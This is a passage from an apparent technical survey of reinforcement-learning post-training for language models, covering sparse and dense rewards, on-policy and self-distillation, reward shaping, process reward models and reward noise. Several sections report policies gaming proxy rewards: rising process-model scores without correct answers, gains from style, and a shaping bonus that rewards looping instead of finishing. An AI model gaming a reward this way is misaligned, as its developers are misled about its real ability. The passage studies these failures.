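Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting success rate matters. They trained models by rewarding only outputs that contained an exact film quotation. They had first fine-tuned copies of the models on the quotation to make it more likely. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation, in percent.

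| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, fine-tuned on the quotation | 7.96 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the quotation | 42.8 | 100.0 |

Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. The two versions of Qwen3-8B, which differ only in the fine-tuning, give the clearest comparison. Clay and colleagues also trained copies of the models to avoid the quotation, and none of the copies ever produced it.

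A sparse reward caused this failure. When Clay and colleagues instead used a more detailed reward, based on each output's similarity to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training on the final answer alone, and 92.2% after training with partial credit for five intermediate results.

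A starting rate of about 4% was enough for the quotation but not for the AIME problem, so no single threshold applies to every task. Even with partial credit, a model that the researchers had trained against the right answer never reached it, although its average reward rose to about 0.6 as it recovered some of the intermediate steps. The experiment covered only one problem, and the researchers needed its solution to design the partial credit.

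### Credit assignment

Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the policy gets each one right with probability 90%, independently of the others. About 12% of attempts succeed. A failed attempt contains on average about 18 right steps and 2 wrong ones, and GRPO makes all 20 less probable. Over many attempts, the penalties on right steps average out, because a right step appears in every success but only in some failures, so the learner can still discover which steps matter, but it needs more attempts.

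Two theoretical results from 2025 seem to disagree about how much more data a learner needs with outcome feedback than with step feedback. The more optimistic result is in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025), which considers a fixed dataset of attempts with *H* steps each, where the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. With step feedback the learner sees each step's reward, and with outcome feedback it sees only the total. The method fits a reward model whose step values add up to the observed totals. It then uses those values as the missing step rewards and runs any algorithm designed for step feedback.

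With *n* attempts, the fitted rewards misjudge the value of a policy by at most the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the policy visits any combination of situation and action more often than the dataset does. Seeing only totals therefore costs a polynomial factor in the number of steps, where many researchers had expected an exponential one.

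A reward model's errors can cancel within an attempt. It might overrate step 3 and underrate step 9 by the same amount, leaving the total correct. The proof accounts for this by considering situations that many attempts reach by different routes and continue from in different ways. If the errors before such a situation varied from route to route, the errors after it couldn't cancel all of them, and some totals would be visibly wrong.

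To illustrate coverage with the 20 binary choices, suppose first that the reward is the number of right choices. Random attempts take each option half the time, so *C* is 2. For each choice, the learner can compare the average scores of attempts that took one option and attempts that took the other. About 200 random attempts are enough to identify all 20 right choices with roughly 99% probability.

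Suppose the reward is again all or nothing. The value of a choice then depends on whether every earlier choice was right, so the situation has to include that information. Random attempts reach the last choice with a perfect record and then choose correctly only once in a million times, which makes *C* about a million. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is weak. Step feedback in the theorem's sense wouldn't help, because the first 19 step rewards would all be zero. A grader who marks each choice separately supplies information that this reward doesn't contain.

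Language models are usually closer to the second case. The situation is normally the entire text so far, and Jia and colleagues note that covering every situation then means covering every complete attempt.

The pessimistic result comes from *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which studies a learner that collects its own data. The paper first proves another optimistic result, that outcome feedback requires only about *H* times as many attempts as step feedback if some distribution of data could cover everything the candidate policies might do. Exploration alone therefore doesn't create an exponential gap.

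A learner that has to explore can't simply fit a reward model first and then act on it. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the best action earns a total reward of 0.40 and another earns 0.39. A wrong reward model predicts 0.38 for the best action and 0.39 for the other. A learner that starts with this model keeps choosing the second action and gets the predicted 0.39 every time, so it never corrects the model. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward model and the value estimates together, favoring optimistic combinations that fit the data.

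The exponential gap appears in a task with only two steps. The learner picks one of *N* directions in a *d*-dimensional space, where *N* grows exponentially with *d*, and exactly one direction is the best. Let *c* be the cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and the best one. The average rewards are

$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1 + c + \text{bonus}), \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - c)$$

and the bonus is zero unless the learner has picked the best direction. With step feedback, the rewards reveal how close each guess was, as in a game of hot and cold. The learner needs on the order of *d*²/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best reward. In the total, *c* cancels. Every wrong direction earns an average of 2/3, and the learner has to try them one after another.

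Coverage explains the difference between the results. In the two-step task, a dataset would have to be exponentially large to cover all the directions. Chen and colleagues show that step feedback can succeed without such coverage, because the structure of its rewards lets the learner infer the value of untried directions from a few guesses. Outcome feedback gives only the sum of the rewards, which destroys that structure. So outcome feedback is nearly as good as step feedback when the data cover the relevant behaviour, but can be exponentially worse when the learner has to rely on the structure of the step rewards.

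Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, applies the same concern to long processes. In this model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad early step by a factor η. With *n* attempts and an initial signal of strength Δ², the final outcome is informative only about steps within roughly

$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps of the end. Emadi's example is a semiconductor line with 50 stages, η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2. Final tests on 10,000 wafers reach back about 47 stages, so the line needs at least one intermediate check. Doubling the number of wafers would add only about four stages. At η = 0.90, the same tests reach back 72 stages and no intermediate check is necessary.

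Sampling more attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does, helps less when their outcomes are correlated. At a pairwise correlation of 0.1, any number of attempts is equivalent to at most 10 independent ones. Emadi notes that the setting lies outside the guarantee of Jia and colleagues because *C* grows exponentially with length. The difficulty also depends on the task. In the arithmetic example, a wrong subtraction almost always makes the final sum wrong, whereas a clumsy but recoverable early step in a long proof affects the outcome much less.

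### Information

If a policy succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in a correct pass or fail verdict is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail verdict carries an average of 1 bit of information when half the attempts succeed, but only about 0.08 bits when 1% do, because the learner expects a failure and almost always sees one. The blog post *bits per sample* expresses the information gained per unit of computation as samples per unit of computation times bits per sample. Reinforcement learning does badly on both, since the model may have to write tens of thousands of tokens to get one verdict, which carries at most 1 bit on average.

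John Schulman derives a limit on how much information about the reward a policy-gradient update can contain in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), published by the AI company Thinking Machines. The update is the direction that would make the attempt more probable, multiplied by the advantage. The direction depends only on the policy and the attempt, so the update can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage does, which is about one bit for a pass or fail verdict. If no attempt ever succeeds, the advantage is always zero and the updates contain no information about the reward.

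If this argument is right, reinforcement learning needs little storage capacity. Schulman and colleagues tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of information. If only 1% of the attempts had succeeded, the limit would have been about 26,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA added 3 million weights to a model with 8 billion and matched the peak performance of training all the weights. In supervised training on large datasets, however, small versions of LoRA fell behind, as expected if each token carries information of its own.

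The limit applies to policy-gradient methods such as GRPO. Thinking Machines notes that an algorithm could learn more from each attempt if it also learned to predict its environment. The model may also have already had most of the necessary skills and needed only a small change, which would explain the experiment more simply.

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that counting bits understates the value of a verdict. Reinforcement learning often turns a model that can barely do a task into one that does it reliably within a few hundred to a few thousand updates. Supervised training on the model's own successful attempts provides a signal for every token but usually works less well. The post speculates that this is because most of the bits in supervised training concern wording that doesn't affect success, whereas every bit of a verdict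 concerns success. On this view, a few bits are enough to adjust a capable model but could never teach a model language from scratch. The argument assumes that the reward measures what the designer wants.

### On-policy distillation

If a stronger model is available, it can grade every token of an attempt. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a simple version of the method:

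1. The student model writes an attempt.
2. The teacher model reads the attempt once and calculates the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token gets its own advantage, the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

4. The trainer updates the student as in GRPO, using these advantages.

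In the arithmetic example, suppose the student writes a wrong digit in the subtraction. The student gave that digit a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, so its advantage is ln(0.01/0.5) = −3.9. If the student then adds correctly, starting from the wrong number, the teacher's probabilities for the later digits will mostly be close to the student's. Those digits will have advantages close to zero, so the update will mainly affect the step that went wrong.

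Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as an arithmetic problem and missed that the ice would melt. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began misleading lines of reasoning. The final answer, though wrong, received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from what came before.

The savings can be large. Thinking Machines cites results from Qwen3's developers, who applied each method to a model that had already learned from a teacher's written solutions. The scores are percentages on AIME'24 (the competition's 2024 edition) and GPQA-Diamond (a difficult science test).

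| | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | not reported | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the time. However, its 1,800 hours can't include training the teacher, since reinforcement learning on the student alone took longer than that. The teacher also provided knowledge that the student would otherwise have had to discover, so the difference can't be attributed to denser feedback alone.

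A second experiment comes closer to doing so. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then distilled the resulting teacher into a fresh copy of the same base model. The student reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had needed 70. Because distillation also used shorter attempts and smaller batches, it took 50 to 100 times less computation overall. The student came close to the teacher's AIME score even when it practised on only one problem, with 256 attempts in each of 20 updates.

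Distillation removes most of the difficulty of credit assignment and limited information, but the first run, which trained the teacher, still had to explore to find the strategy that the second one copied. Developers of the most capable models may have no stronger teacher to use.

A stronger model isn't always a better teacher. The student has to give some probability to the tokens the teacher prefers, or it will never write them and the teacher can't reinforce them, so developers usually begin with supervised training on a teacher's solutions. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model with several teachers and found that success depended less on a teacher's ability than on whether its token scores separated the student's right attempts from its wrong ones. With weaker teachers, the student improved faster at first but plateaued earlier.

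*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) found runs in which learning stalled while the student and teacher still disagreed considerably. This didn't happen when the teacher was made by training the student further with reinforcement learning, as in the Thinking Machines experiment. That experiment may therefore show on-policy distillation at its best. When the student and teacher have little in common, the student's new attempts can also drift into text on which the teacher gives poor guidance. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) got better results for such pairs by reusing attempts the student had written before training.

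### Self-distillation from written feedback

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* replaces the stronger teacher with the model itself, after it has read written feedback on its attempt. In this method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the advantage of a token in attempt *y* at problem *x* with feedback *f* is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

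In one example, the task is to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. The model's code includes *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n". Given this comment, the model lowers the probability of the few tokens that caused the error and leaves most of the others nearly unchanged. This takes little extra computation because the model doesn't have to write a new solution.

SDPO can learn from a group in which every attempt fails, as long as feedback from the environment explains the failures. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. SDPO also needed only about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions when it was applied to individual problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving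 in 64 attempts.

When the environment returns only a pass or fail, SDPO shows the model a successful attempt from the same group. Like GRPO, it then depends on a first success, but it learns more from that success. On science questions and tool use, its average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. After five hours of training, Qwen3-8B scored higher with SDPO than with GRPO in chemistry (80.9% vs. 74.5%) but lower in biology (56.8% vs. 59.9%).

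Later studies are less favourable. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) tested SDPO and a related method on models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, in programming, science, tool use and mathematics. The reported gains didn't consistently carry over to unseen problems, and most came from overfitting or the transfer of existing reasoning habits. The direction of the self-distillation updates was also only weakly related to the one that would most directly increase the expected reward. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), Qwen3-8B-Base's mathematics score fell to zero within 20 steps of training with SDPO.

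One likely cause is that a model that has seen the answer doesn't need to express uncertainty. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation can suppress expressions of uncertainty, and that too much suppression harms reasoning even when the model trains only on correct solutions. Words such as "wait" often precede a check or a change of approach, and a model without the answer still needs those steps. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports similar damage to how models search for solutions when they have room for long reasoning.

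The feedback-informed probabilities are thus a dense but biased signal, and the bias matters most once the verdicts become informative. For this reason, *I-SDPO* (2026) uses self-distillation mainly for problems on which every attempt fails and relies on the reward once successes appear. Its average accuracy on science questions was 70.3%, 13.6 points above GRPO and 4.6 above SDPO alone. That result comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, and one benchmark.

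## Does denser feedback produce a better or sturdier policy?

Dense feedback often makes a policy improve faster per update, but there is little evidence that the finished policy is better or copes better with changed conditions. One reason is that dense feedback usually must come from a proxy. A program can check a final answer, but grading the intermediate steps requires a distance measure, a learned score or a teacher's preferences, and any of these can be wrong. Several recent methods therefore use a dense proxy to guide learning but still define the goal with a sparse, reliable signal.

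### Potential-based reward shaping

Adding step rewards to a task can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that can't. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that expresses how promising the state looks. Each move from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns the extra reward

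$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay.

Over a whole attempt of *T* moves, each intermediate state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every final state has a potential of zero, the added rewards total −Φ(*s*₀) whatever the learner does. This changes the return of all policies equally, so their ranking stays the same.

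In this example, a learner moves through a loop of three states, A, B and C, with potentials 0, 1 and 2. From C, it can either return to A or move to a goal, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the attempt. The table compares potential-based shaping with a bonus for every step forward, at γ = 0.9.

| Move | Potential-based reward | Simple bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +0.9 | +1 |
| B to C | +0.8 | +1 |
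| C back to A | −2 | 0 |
| C to the goal | −2 | 0 |

With the potential-based reward, a lap earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0, and going straight to the goal earns 4.05, the same as without shaping. With the simple bonus, a lap earns 1.9. Circling forever then earns 7.0 and going to the goal earns 5.95, so the best policy is to keep circling and never finish the task.

Small departures from the formula can matter too. If the designer leaves out γ and rewards the plain difference in potential, the agent earns 0.28 for a lap. That is too little to change the best policy here, but it would be enough if the goal were worth less than about 0.9. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added reward without the potential-based form changes the best policy in at least one task.

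The theorem doesn't guarantee that shaping speeds up learning. A potential of zero everywhere has no effect, and one that assigns a high value to a dead end will draw the learner there first. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which a neural network trained for a limited time may never reach. When a network only approximates the value of each state, shaping can change the policy that training produces, for better or worse.

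In the standard version of GRPO, potential-based shaping has no effect. GRPO adds up the rewards of each attempt. Without discounting, shaping therefore adds the same −Φ(*s*₀) to every attempt at the same problem, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Shaping can only help an algorithm that gives different steps different credit.

### The cost of accurate step rewards

A trainer can get fairly accurate step rewards by sampling. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, a preregistered study with 1,668 runs on six small models. They cut each solution at five points and let the model write up to four new endings from each cut. The share of endings that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point, and each segment's credit is the change in this estimate from the segment's start to its end. In the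 arithmetic example, if half the endings succeed from just before the subtraction and none from just after it, the subtraction gets −0.5. This credit has the form of undiscounted potential-based shaping, with the estimated chance of success as the potential.

The extra endings made up 91% of the tokens the model generated. After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 1.5 points higher on mathematics problems with the step rewards than with plain GRPO. But with the same number of generated tokens, plain GRPO could make 584 updates instead of 50, and it finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead.

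Versions that used less computation narrowed the gap without closing it. With one sampled ending per cut instead of four, the step rewards trailed plain GRPO by 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal time. Singh and colleagues also gave four variants as much training time as a full run of plain GRPO, and none did better than GRPO. They then tried replacing the sampled endings with a small model that predicts the chance of success. One version of this model finished 0.7 points ahead of GRPO at equal tokens and 0.7 points behind at equal time.

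In a separate experiment, weighting the step rewards too heavily reduced accuracy even with equal numbers of updates. A low weight changed accuracy by less than 3 points, but a high weight reduced it by 12.4. The step rewards still pointed towards higher accuracy on fresh samples, so a wrong direction doesn't explain the loss. With the high weight, the policy moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as with the low weight, which suggests that it over-optimised the reward.

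These results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters and fairly short solutions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier method, VinePPO, outperformed GRPO when it used nine endings per step and models already fine-tuned on the task. But their results show that comparing methods per update can reverse the ranking. Using the same budget to choose problems that the model would solve about half the time helped more, although it improved only two of the six models on the main set of problems, by 0.8 and 1.7 points.

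### Process reward models

A process reward model, a network that scores each reasoning step in a solution, avoids most of this computation. It is trained on human judgements of steps or on sampled endings like those above. The simplest way to use one is to combine its step scores into a single reward for the attempt, which replaces the verifier's score.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) explains why this is risky. Common methods take the minimum or product of the scores, so one misjudged step can spoil the reward for a whole solution. The product also penalises length, so four steps that score 0.95 each give 0.81, but twenty give 0.36. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but many correct solutions to harder problems scored low. When Agrawal and colleagues trained on the combined score, it rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat.

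Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 71.11% to 31.16% in the run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In another study they review, 43% of the reward that a policy had gained from a process reward model disappeared when its answers were reworded, so much of the gain had come from style.

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, VeriGate, uses the process reward model only where the verifier gives no guidance. If a group contains both right and wrong attempts, training is identical to GRPO. If every attempt fails, each step receives the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, and the algorithm normalises these sums across the group. After one pass through the training data, the 1.5B model still failed every attempt on 39.9% of MATH problems and 78.2% of problems in the harder DAPO-MATH set. Across six benchmarks, VeriGate raised average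 accuracy by about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for a 7B model.

Normalising removes some opportunities for cheating, because a trick that raises all the sums for a problem by the same amount doesn't change the advantages. But a trick that raises every step's own score by the same amount still works, because the sums grow with the number of steps that remain. Suppose that every step of two failed attempts scores 0.5. The sums average 0.75 for an attempt with two steps and 1.25 for one with four, so the longer attempt gets more credit although its steps are no better.

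*ReCode* (2025), a method for training models to write code, uses the opposite condition and counts a program's reasoning score only if the program passes its tests. The policy gets no credit for impressive reasoning that leads to broken code, and it can still learn when every attempt passes. However, the score doesn't help on problems that the model always fails, which is where VeriGate uses it.

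### Direct comparisons of dense and sparse rewards

Few experiments train otherwise identical policies on dense and sparse rewards and compare their performance, especially under changed conditions. Two recent experiments and an older one had different results.

In *SA-VLA*, Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The simulated tasks involved picking up and placing objects, with changes to the camera's viewpoint or the starting arrangement. The policy received the sparse reward only for success. The dense reward added credit for every reduction in the distance between the gripper and the object, then between the object and its destination, and finally for moving the gripper away. With two seeds per setting, the policy succeeded in 83.0% of attempts after training with the dense reward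 and 77.5% with the sparse one.

This result doesn't show that dense rewards make a policy sturdier, because the same model had already scored 83.25% before any reinforcement learning. The dense reward prevented a drop in the score but did not raise it. Adding a method that adapts the exploration noise to the scene raised the score only to 83.75%. Training also used a sample of the altered tasks, so the experiment didn't test how the policies would handle a new kind of change.

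In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed between two and eight paragraphs from long documents and trained language models to put them back in order. The dense reward was the share of paragraphs in the right place, and the sparse reward required a perfect order. Both rewards are equally accurate, since both come from the original document. On RULER, a test of how well models use long texts, Llama-3.1-8B did about equally well with either reward, but Qwen2.5-7B did much worse with the sparse one.

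The two rewards differ most on the hardest examples. With two paragraphs, the rewards are identical because either both paragraphs are in place or neither is. With eight, a random order is perfect once in 40,320 tries, but about 63% of random orders put at least one paragraph in the right place. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the rarity of rewards made Qwen's training unstable, but this doesn't explain why Llama was unaffected. They don't mention repeated seeds in their description of the training, so chance may account for part of the difference.

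In the older experiment, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a block (*Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*). A network estimated the block's position from a camera image, with an average error of 1.4 cm, and the dense reward depended on the estimated distance. The arm received the sparse reward only when the gripper touched the block. A third version, Dense2Sparse, began with the dense reward and switched to the sparse one after a set number of episodes. To make the position estimates worse, the researchers turned the camera by 5° or 10° during training. The table gives the approximate final score per episode with three seeds, calculated from the block's true position.

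| Camera | Sparse | Dense | Dense, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place | 120 | 165 | 175 |
| Turned by 5° | 80 | 155 | 175 |
| Turned by 10° | 55 | 105 | 175 |

Dense2Sparse succeeded in every test at all three camera positions, while the success rate with the sparse reward fell from 95% to 50% and then 33%. On the harder task of lifting the block, success rates were 60% with the sparse reward, 65% with the dense reward and 99% with Dense2Sparse. The turned camera also distorted what the policy saw, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of errors in the reward. The results still suggest that a dense reward can help at first but limit the final policy.

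This evidence is too limited to settle the question. It covers one robot model with two seeds, two language models without reported repeats, and one simulated arm with three seeds. Dense rewards did better than sparse ones in most comparisons, but there was no difference for Llama. In both robot experiments, the altered conditions were present during training, so neither tested how a finished policy responds to new conditions.

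### Dense rewards for exploration

Dense2Sparse relies on switching at a good moment. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, avoid this choice by never updating the final policy on the dense reward. Their method, Reward-Swap Policy Optimization, repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current policy and train the copy on a dense reward for three updates.
2. Let the copy attempt new tasks, replace the dense rewards for these attempts with the true outcomes, and store them.
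3. Train the original policy on outcomes for three updates. One eighth of each batch consists of stored attempts, with the most successful ones first, and the rest are the policy's own attempts.
4. Discard the copy and the stored attempts, and start again from the updated policy.

The dense reward therefore affects which attempts the policy trains on, but not the scores those attempts receive. If the copy learns to exploit a flaw in the dense reward, its useless attempts fail the outcome check and are unlikely to enter the batch.

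Liu and colleagues tested RSPO on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Their dense reward came from a model trained to divide an attempt's final outcome among its steps. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds. PPO is an older algorithm, related to GRPO, that trains a second network to estimate expected rewards.

| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with RSPO | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with RSPO |
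|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 69.0 | 74.7 | 65.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PPO | 68.0 | 76.6 | 57.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 78.4 | 80.2 | 68.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 80.7 | 83.1 | 70.6 | 74.0 |

All the differences favour RSPO, but several are no larger than the variation between seeds, which reached 7 points for some settings. The comparison also leaves out much of the computation. With the published settings, RSPO generates 896 attempts for every three updates of the final policy, compared with 384 for GRPO.

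A control experiment suggests that the extra attempts aren't the whole explanation. When Liu and colleagues trained the copy on outcomes instead of dense rewards, the WebShop success rate was 64.1%, about the same as GRPO alone. When they used only the dense reward and skipped the swap, success rose and then fell, while the dense reward kept rising.

RSPO tolerates some error in the dense reward. In a separate set of runs, its success rate was 66.4% with the original dense reward and 64.1% with a small amount of random noise added. With three times as much noise, it was 60.9%, slightly below the 61.7% of GRPO alone, so the noise removed RSPO's benefit but did little further harm. Training the copy for five or ten updates per cycle also removed the benefit.

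### Verifiers that filter a teacher's signal

On-policy distillation has a similar weakness, because a teacher can assign high probability to a wrong solution or low probability to a right one. Suppose a student solves the running example by adding first and then subtracting, an order its teacher rarely uses. Ordinary distillation would make this correct solution less likely.

Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, use the verifier to filter out such cases. Their method, RG-OPD, compares the probability that the teacher and the student each give to the whole attempt. It trains on the teacher's token probabilities in only two situations:

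- the attempt has a positive advantage and the teacher finds it more likely than the student does;
- the attempt has a zero or negative advantage and the teacher finds it less likely than the student does.

It ignores every other attempt. In the example, the solution is right but the teacher assigns it a low probability, so the student keeps its own approach.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues distilled a 14B model into a 1.5B one and tested it on six benchmarks for mathematics, programming and instruction following. With long answers allowed, the average score was 45.6 for the original student, 50.9 after ordinary distillation and 53.7 with RG-OPD. Instruction following, however, got worse with both methods, though less so with RG-OPD. The three seeds varied only the evaluation, so they give little evidence of how much the result would vary between training runs.

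The rule fails when every attempt in a group is right, because all the advantages are then zero and the method treats the attempts as wrong. It trains the student towards the teacher exactly when the teacher assigns a lower probability to a right solution, which is the mistake the filter should prevent. Using the verdict instead of the advantage would avoid this.

Other methods apply the filter elsewhere. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) has the teacher attempt each problem first. If the verifier finds the teacher reliable on that problem, the student learns from the teacher. Otherwise, the student trains with GRPO. When training covered several subjects, this raised the average over seven benchmarks by 1.14 points for a 4B student and 0.95 for a 35B student, compared with ordinary distillation. *DiffGate* (2026) applies the teacher's guidance only to selected failed attempts. Shi and colleagues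 criticise earlier methods that combine verdicts with teacher signals for relying on fixed rules, and the gap in RG-OPD is an example of how such a rule can fail.

All of these filters depend on the verifier. If it wrongly rejects a solution, RG-OPD may train the student away from a correct approach.

### Sparse rewards for the teacher, dense feedback for the student

A developer who wants a small model can also train a stronger one first. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, argue that scarce problems with checkable answers should be used to train the strongest model available. A strong model succeeds often enough to learn from sparse rewards, and it can then give dense feedback to the smaller one.

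Their method trains a large teacher with GRPO, then trains the student on the teacher's written solutions, and finally uses on-policy distillation to train the student further. The table shows the percent accuracy of a 1.7B student with an 8B teacher when one stage is missing.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student, no teacher | 75.9 | 19.8 |
| Full method | 79.3 | 25.2 |
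| Without GRPO on the teacher | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| Without the teacher's written solutions | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| Without on-policy distillation | 76.0 | 22.4 |

The student did worse with dense feedback from the untrained teacher than when trained directly on sparse rewards. A 14B teacher without GRPO training was hardly better than the 8B one, at 72.8% on MATH-500. Sang and colleagues found the same order when they used a 70B Llama model to teach an 8B one. The student scored 55.4% with the untrained teacher, 59.8% when trained directly with GRPO, and 62.1% with the trained teacher. The teacher's training on the sparse reward mattered more than its size or the density of its feedback.

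Sparse rewards also became more useful to the student after distillation. Sang and colleagues used half of the problems for the teacher and the distillation, which brought the student to 75.4% on MATH-500. GRPO on the other half raised this to 78.5%, while further training on the first half raised it only to 75.7%. Giving all the problems to the teacher produced a slightly higher score of 79.3%, but the 0.8-point difference is about the size of the statistical error.

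The comparison holds the number of labelled problems constant but not the computation, and training an 8B teacher takes much more of it than training a 1.7B student. The advantage is therefore clearest when checkable problems are scarce or when one teacher can train many students.

The opposite order makes sense when a dense reward is available only in a simulator. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025), which studies self-driving cars, trains a teacher on a dense reward until the teacher stops improving, then freezes it. The student practises with only the sparse reward while learning to match the teacher's internal model of how the road scene develops. The student can therefore benefit from what the dense reward taught the teacher without having to maximise that reward itself.

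## Does random reward noise slow reinforcement learning or change its result?

In theory, random errors in the reward slow reinforcement learning but don't change its final result, provided that the verifier is better than chance (J > 0). In practice, training stops after a limited number of updates and often includes a KL penalty, and either can cause slower learning to result in a lower final score. When researchers flipped rewards at random, the final score fell by anywhere from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points.

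### An equation for wrong answers

Rad and colleagues derived an equation for how GRPO changes *p*, the probability that a policy answers a given problem wrongly. They used a mean-field approximation, which replaces the random updates of training with their average.

1. Find the advantage gap. On average, right attempts earn J more reward than wrong ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, *s*(*p*), which turns the gap into J/*s*(*p*). The rewards average *q* = 1 − FNR − J*p*, and because each is 0 or 1, *s*(*p*) = √(*q*(1 − *q*)).
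2. Find the average update. Suppose a single number *z* controls *p* through the logistic function. Reinforcing a wrong attempt raises *z* in proportion to 1 − *p*, and reinforcing a right one lowers it in proportion to *p*. Wrong attempts make up a share *p* of the sample and right ones a share 1 − *p*, so *z* changes on average by −η*p*(1 − *p*)J/*s*(*p*), where η is the learning rate.
3. Convert the change in *z* into a change in *p*. A small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much.

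Together these give

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the average direction of the updates. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the updates have no average direction and *p* only drifts at random.

Because of the squared factors, learning is slow when the policy is nearly always wrong or nearly always right. At *p* = 1 the rate is zero, because the policy never produces a right attempt to reinforce. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) describes a case close to this with OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model. With one prompt, the model solved 0.08% of GSM8K problems. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and a run of 200 updates with 32 groups each would yield only about 40 useful groups. Adding three worked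 examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3% and the share of useful groups to 80%. Training then more than doubled the model's accuracy.

False positives can hide this problem. With an FPR of 0.1, more than half of the groups with no correct attempts would contain both rewarded and unrewarded attempts, so training would appear active. But at a success rate of 0.08% and an FNR of 0.3, only about one rewarded attempt in 180 would be correct.

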